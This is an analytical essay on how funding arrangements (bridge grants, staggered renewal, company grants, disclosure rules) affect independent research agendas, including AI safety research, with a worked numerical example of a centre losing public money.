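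When the gambling levy replaced voluntary donations in Britain, the new funding caused difficulties for some charities, so the government set up a three-month transition fund from April 2026, according to SBC News' *Government clears the air for gambling charities with transition grants* (2026). Parliament had heard four months earlier that the levy's own prevention grants would be available in April. The fund is only a loose parallel to research funding because these charities help people harmed by gambling. It was also much shorter than the two years for which Howard Hughes keeps paying investigators whose appointments it does not renew.

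Staggering grants requires more applications. The director of an institute with five staggered five-year grants faces a sponsor's renewal decision every year, although each decision affects only a fifth of that money. Staggering also doesn't protect the institute when all its sponsors change their minds for the same reason. The drawback of bridge funding is that it may only delay a closure.

### A centre that loses half its money

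An invented centre shows what the director could do in each case. It spends £5m a year, half of it public, and loses the public half after ten years. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Each of the centre's 40 researchers costs £125,000 a year. Public money pays for 20 people on basic research, and company money pays for 20 on applied research.
- Companies are willing to replace the whole £2.5m, but will let only a fifth of the new money, £0.5m, go to basic research.
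- The bridge lasts two years, and each year the government pays two-thirds of what it paid the year before. The National Science Foundation used the same reduction for its engineering centres.
- Under staggered renewal, the public half consists of five grants of £0.5m a year, and one ends each year. The government stops renewing them at the end of year ten.
- In the bridge and staggered cases, the centre finds no new public or charitable sponsor, and accepts the companies' offer only when the public money has gone.

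The centre's spending on basic research, in millions of pounds, would then be:

| | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 12 | Year 13 | Year 14 | Year 15 | Total, years 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company replacement | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Two-year bridge | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Staggered renewal | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

If a company replaces the original funding, the director keeps four theorists and gives the other 16 posts to applied work. The centre's income never falls, so a survey of whether centres survive would count this as a complete success.

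With the bridge, the director can keep about 13 theorists in the first year and nine in the second. Doctoral students who are nearly done can finish, but it would be unwise to start any project that needs more than two years. Under staggered renewal, the number of theorists falls more slowly, to 16, 12, 8 and 4 in successive years, and the director learns of the problem at the first missed renewal, four years before the last public money runs out. If finding a new donor took three years, the director would still have eight theorists in the third year, compared with four in the other two cases.

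Staggering looks best in the table partly because it costs the government more. The bridge uses £2.8m of public money after year ten and produces £1.8m more basic research than company replacement, or about 64p per public pound. Staggering uses £5m and produces £3m more, or 60p per pound. Both arrangements add less research than the government spends because the centre gives up some company money while it waits. The particular advantage of staggering is that it gives the centre more time to find another sponsor.

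The result also depends on how much of their new money the companies let the centre spend on basic research. If the share is more than about 55%, the centre would do more basic research by accepting their offer at once. The engineering centres' directors found most companies unwilling to pay for long and risky basic research, so the share may be closer to a fifth, but that is still a guess.

### Direct company grants

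Company grants are quick to arrange and can come with data, models or computing power that nobody else can offer. The company chooses whom to help and can limit its help to a particular subject, as Nvidia did in October 2026 when it pledged computing power for British laboratories.

*What, Me Worry?* (2021) compares two bodies of research on academics' work with companies. Specialists in research policy are generally positive, having found that academics who work with companies publish more papers, often in better journals. One study they cite found the benefit reversed once companies were involved in more than 30–40% of an academic's projects. Other studies found that researchers with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse to share their data, methods or materials, and to delay publication.

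Philosophers of science are much more critical, because they study cases in which companies distorted research questions, methods or results. The two groups hardly read each other's work. Major reviews from the two fields each cite more than 100 works but have no source in common.

The disagreement between policy researchers and philosophers matters less for agendas than it seems, because neither approach measures what an institute's researchers would have studied with other funding. Policy researchers count papers and citations, and a company could raise both while moving an institute from theory to testing. The philosophers' cases show that companies can do serious harm, but not how often.

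The main danger for a safety institute is depending on a company that can withdraw funding or model access when a finding is unwelcome. The 30–40% figure for company funding refers to how much individual academics publish, so it does not show how much company funding an institute can accept and stay independent.

### Whether disclosure rules work

The usual remedy for company influence is to make researchers disclose it. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (Graham, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 81 papers published between 2009 and 2023 on such rules in drug and medical device research. It concluded that disclosure is not particularly effective at reducing the risk of bias.

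Researchers often don't follow disclosure rules. Most medical journals require authors to disclose conflicts of interest, but in the median study of compliance, only a third of articles contained the required statement. When researchers compared authors' statements with public records of company payments, the two matched completely in 37% of cases in the median study, with individual studies ranging from 1% to 94%. The low figures in social media research are therefore not unusual.

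Disclosure also seems to have little effect on readers. In one survey, American obstetricians said that doctors should discount claims by researchers with a conflict of interest, but a randomised test found that obstetricians did not. A randomised trial with French family doctors found no evidence that disclosure changed their confidence in a study's conclusions. Peer reviewers for an emergency medicine journal said they were concerned about conflicts but generally took no action.

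Better rules can at least produce more disclosure. After a German medical journal adopted an international standard, its authors reported significantly more conflicts of interest than those at journals that had not changed their forms. Graham and colleagues' review is good evidence that disclosure alone is weak, but they found little or no research on other policies, so the review cannot show whether bans or independent selection would do better.

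Even full disclosure would leave out what matters most for a research agenda, which is the work a funder refused to support. Readers might learn that a company paid for a sound study of chatbot misuse without learning which study it turned down. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, which draws lessons from tobacco, similarly argues that peer review cannot deal with research that is technically sound but distracting. Bero told the National Academies workshop that disclosure helps people study bias but does not remove it. Studying bias is still a good reason to require disclosure, because AI safety has little data on who changed research topics after taking money from which funders.

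Some universities adopted stricter rules and refused tobacco money, and some research funders turned away anybody who accepted it. The gambling researchers' dispute shows the drawback of such a ban in a small field. According to HEI Energy's *Our mission*, HEI's energy programme instead vets its committee members for conflicts before they oversee research, and its board has no affiliation with the sponsors.

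Conflict-of-interest rules for individuals also miss conflicts that belong to an institution. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*, a review of mainly North American work, reports that most institutions have no policy on institutional conflicts. A safety institute that needs a company's permission to test the company's next model has such a conflict, even if none of the institute's staff have ever taken the company's money.

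### Matching arrangements to neglected research

Alignment research can be neglected because it has no near-term use, needs access that only companies can give, may produce unwelcome results, or has no established field. The table shows which of these problems each funding arrangement might help with. "Evidence" means real cases or data from other fields suggest it would help, "theory" means only a model or an argument does, and "untested" means the idea is plausible but has neither kind of support. A dash means there is no particular reason to expect the arrangement to help.

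| Arrangement | No near-term use | Needs companies' models or records | Unwelcome results | No established field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund with independent selection | Theory | Untested | Evidence | Untested |
| Compulsory levy | Theory | – | Theory | Untested |
| Partial lottery | Theory | – | Theory | Theory |
| Long grant | Evidence | – | Untested | Untested |
| Staggered terms with a bridge | Evidence | – | Theory | Untested |
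| Direct company grant | – | Evidence | – | Untested |

The evidence behind these entries varies in strength. HEI's reanalysis is a single case, and its sponsors had asked for the study. The entry for long grants rests mainly on the Howard Hughes comparison. The entry for staggered terms rests mainly on studies of lost and delayed grants, which measured staff and patents more than research topics.

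There is no evidence that any of these arrangements helps research that lacks an established field. Levy money might help. McAlaney hopes that public backing will attract psychologists who have avoided gambling research for fear of damaging their reputations, but UKRI's network opened only in May 2026, so it is too early to know whether it will. Experiments on how people judge AI could benefit in the same way if a respected public funder paid for them.

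Company grants are the only arrangement supported by evidence for research that needs companies' models or records, but companies are also the sponsors least likely to welcome awkward results. An independent committee could choose the projects while a company supplied the access, but the company could still decide what to provide. Researchers in one of Meta's programmes waited almost two years for data that turned out to be seriously incomplete. A safety fund could guard against this by agreeing in advance which models and records the company must provide, by when, and who may check that they are complete.
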